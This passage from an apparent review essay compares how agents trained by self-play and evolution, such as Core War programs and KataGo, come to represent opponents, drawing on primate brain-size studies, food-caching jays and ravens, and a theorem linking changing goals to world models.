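Warriors that evolved against a single fixed opponent were specialists. Together they could beat or draw with 96.3% of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one managed only 27.9%. With more rounds against changing opponents, individual warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Later rounds also built on more search, so the changing opponents may not fully explain the improvement.

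Kumar and colleagues didn't measure what the warriors represent, so this growing generality may not reflect growing knowledge of opponents. A simpler possible explanation is that the best warriors tended to run many copies of their process at once, so an opponent had to stop every copy to win. That defence works against almost any attack, including ones the warrior has no information about. KataGo's unnecessary defensive moves similarly saved some of its groups from attacks it hadn't recognised.

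### Primate brains and hidden food

Much of the animal evidence relies on brain size, because researchers can't measure R in a wild monkey. Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He took this as support for the view that the demands of social life drove the growth of primate brains.

The rival explanation is diet. Ripe fruit, unlike leaves, is scattered and available only briefly, so a fruit-eater benefits from remembering where and when to look. Katharine Milton compared two monkeys of similar weight that live in the same Panamanian forest. The spider monkey, which eats mostly fruit, has a brain about twice as heavy as that of the howler monkey, which eats more leaves. But spider monkeys also have a more complicated social life, splitting into small parties and rejoining, so this comparison can't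 show whether diet or social life explains the difference in brain size.

In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry, and found that diet, but not group size, predicted brain size. Lauren Powell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year, but their results changed with the dataset, even when the datasets covered the same species. They doubt that such correlations can identify the pressures that shaped cognition. Diet may also matter simply because fruit provides more readily available energy, which could support a large brain. Group size is a poor measure of deception, because animals in a large herd may deceive each other very little.

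Birds that hide food provide more specific evidence, because other birds steal from them. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let western scrub jays hide food either alone or in view of another jay, then gave them a chance to recover it in private. Jays that had been watched moved much of their food to new places, but only if they had previously stolen from other birds. Having watched others hide food was not enough. Jays may learn about thieves by stealing, much as an agent in self-play learns about its opponent by playing both sides.

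Elske van der Vaart and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2012. They built a computer model in which an onlooker or a failed search raises a bird's stress, and stress makes the bird hide more food. Their virtual birds reproduced much of the jays' behaviour without representing what the onlooker knew. James Thom and Clayton then tested real jays and found no sign that stress made them move more food.

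A jay could still be following a learned rule about visible onlookers. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues addressed this with ravens, which first learned to use a peephole to watch food being hidden next door. Later, with no other bird in view, the ravens heard a recorded raven and guarded their own food if the peephole was open but not if it was closed. This behavior is harder to explain as a reaction to a single cue, though a raven might have linked an open peephole to theft without representing what another bird could see.

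Clark's nutcracker, a less social relative of the jays, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later. The need for food in winter is enough to make that memory useful, so thieves can't be the whole explanation for memory in these birds. The experiments with jays and ravens suggest that competition may add information about other individuals, much as further training improved OpenAI Five's forecasts of enemy attacks.

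### How natural selection differs from training

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Brain tissue uses energy whether or not it is useful, so if a species maintains the tissue for a representation over many generations, the representation probably helps it survive or reproduce. A network in training usually has a fixed number of units, which require the same computation whatever they encode, so it can carry information that does little for its performance, as Llama did with its estimates of opponents' strategies. The simulations by Marstaller and colleagues and by Bejjani and colleagues are closer to machine training in this respect, because their agents didn't need extra energy to run a more complicated network.

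Training also allows far more failure than an animal's life does. OpenAI's seekers could play tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek before they learned to use ramps. A rabbit caught by a fox usually dies, so it can't learn by repeating the failure. A species can still adapt, because the survivors of many encounters pass on their tendencies, but each inherited change takes at least a generation.

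Opponents keep adapting to each other in both self-play and evolution. In self-play, an agent and its opponent usually share a network and therefore its blind spots, which is how KataGo came to misjudge rings. A fox and a rabbit have separate brains and come from separate lineages. The stakes also differ. In a zero-sum game, one side's loss always equals the other's gain, but Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in 1979 that a rabbit loses its life if it is caught, while a fox loses only a meal if the rabbit escapes, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit.

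A trained network keeps everything its weights encode, including facts about particular maps or opponents. An animal inherits much less. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes the knowledge a species passes on through its DNA from the memory an individual forms with its nervous system. For example, a nutcracker can inherit an ability to remember places, but not the location of this year's seeds.

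Marstaller and colleagues draw the same distinction for their agents, which evolved the capacity to represent blocks but formed the representations while watching each block fall. Bejjani and colleagues' agents are closer to trained networks, since they inherit their parents' weights and learn nothing during their lives.

Language models differ most from animals in their starting point. Before red-team training or self-play begins, they have already learned from a vast amount of human text, including descriptions of lies, games and attacks. In Digital Red Queen, programs that the language model wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average, so evolving against opponents added a great deal. But the model already knew something about programming and received a short manual for the game's language. If a language model represents its opponent after adversarial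 training, researchers need to test the same model before that training to tell whether the representation is new.

### Goals without a second chance

Richens and colleagues think their theorem could make Dunbar's theory, among others, unnecessary. In their view, an animal that had to reach ordinary goals at the first attempt would need a world model, which could then support other abilities, such as imagining alternatives or reasoning about intentions.

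Having only one attempt doesn't by itself make an internal model necessary, because selection can shape a species' behavior even when every mistake is fatal. Suppose that reaching water takes ten left-or-right choices and any mistake kills the animal. An animal that guesses has one chance in 1,024, so in a population of 10,000 about ten will succeed by luck. If the water stays in the same place and their offspring inherit the same turns, the species acquires a fixed habit, and none of its members needs a model. Similarly, a cockroach may get only one chance to escape a toad, but a reflex to run from a gust of air is enough.

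If the water moves every year, the inherited turns are useless, and each animal has to work out a route from what it has observed. An animal therefore needs a model when mistakes are fatal and its goals also change. The theorem accounts for changing goals by requiring competence at many different ones, but it doesn't explain why goals varied for real animals. Rivals and thieves could have caused the variation, as could ripening fruit, and the studies of primate diet make it hard to insist on a social cause.

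Sterelny's argument is less exposed to this challenge than Dunbar's because it mostly concerns a different problem. The theorem is about what an agent must know about the results of its actions, and it assumes that the agent can always see which state the world is in. Sterelny's deceived animals have trouble seeing which state the world is in. A firefly that could always see whether a flash came from a mate or a predator wouldn't need a second cue. Cifuentes's extension to hidden states doesn't help with this problem, since the goals it covers can be met by wandering at random.

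Changing goals could therefore explain why an animal needs a transition model even if it lives alone, but they don't explain why it should check several cues before deciding what is in front of it. Deception is one reason to check several cues, and poor sensors, like those of the block-catching agents, are another.
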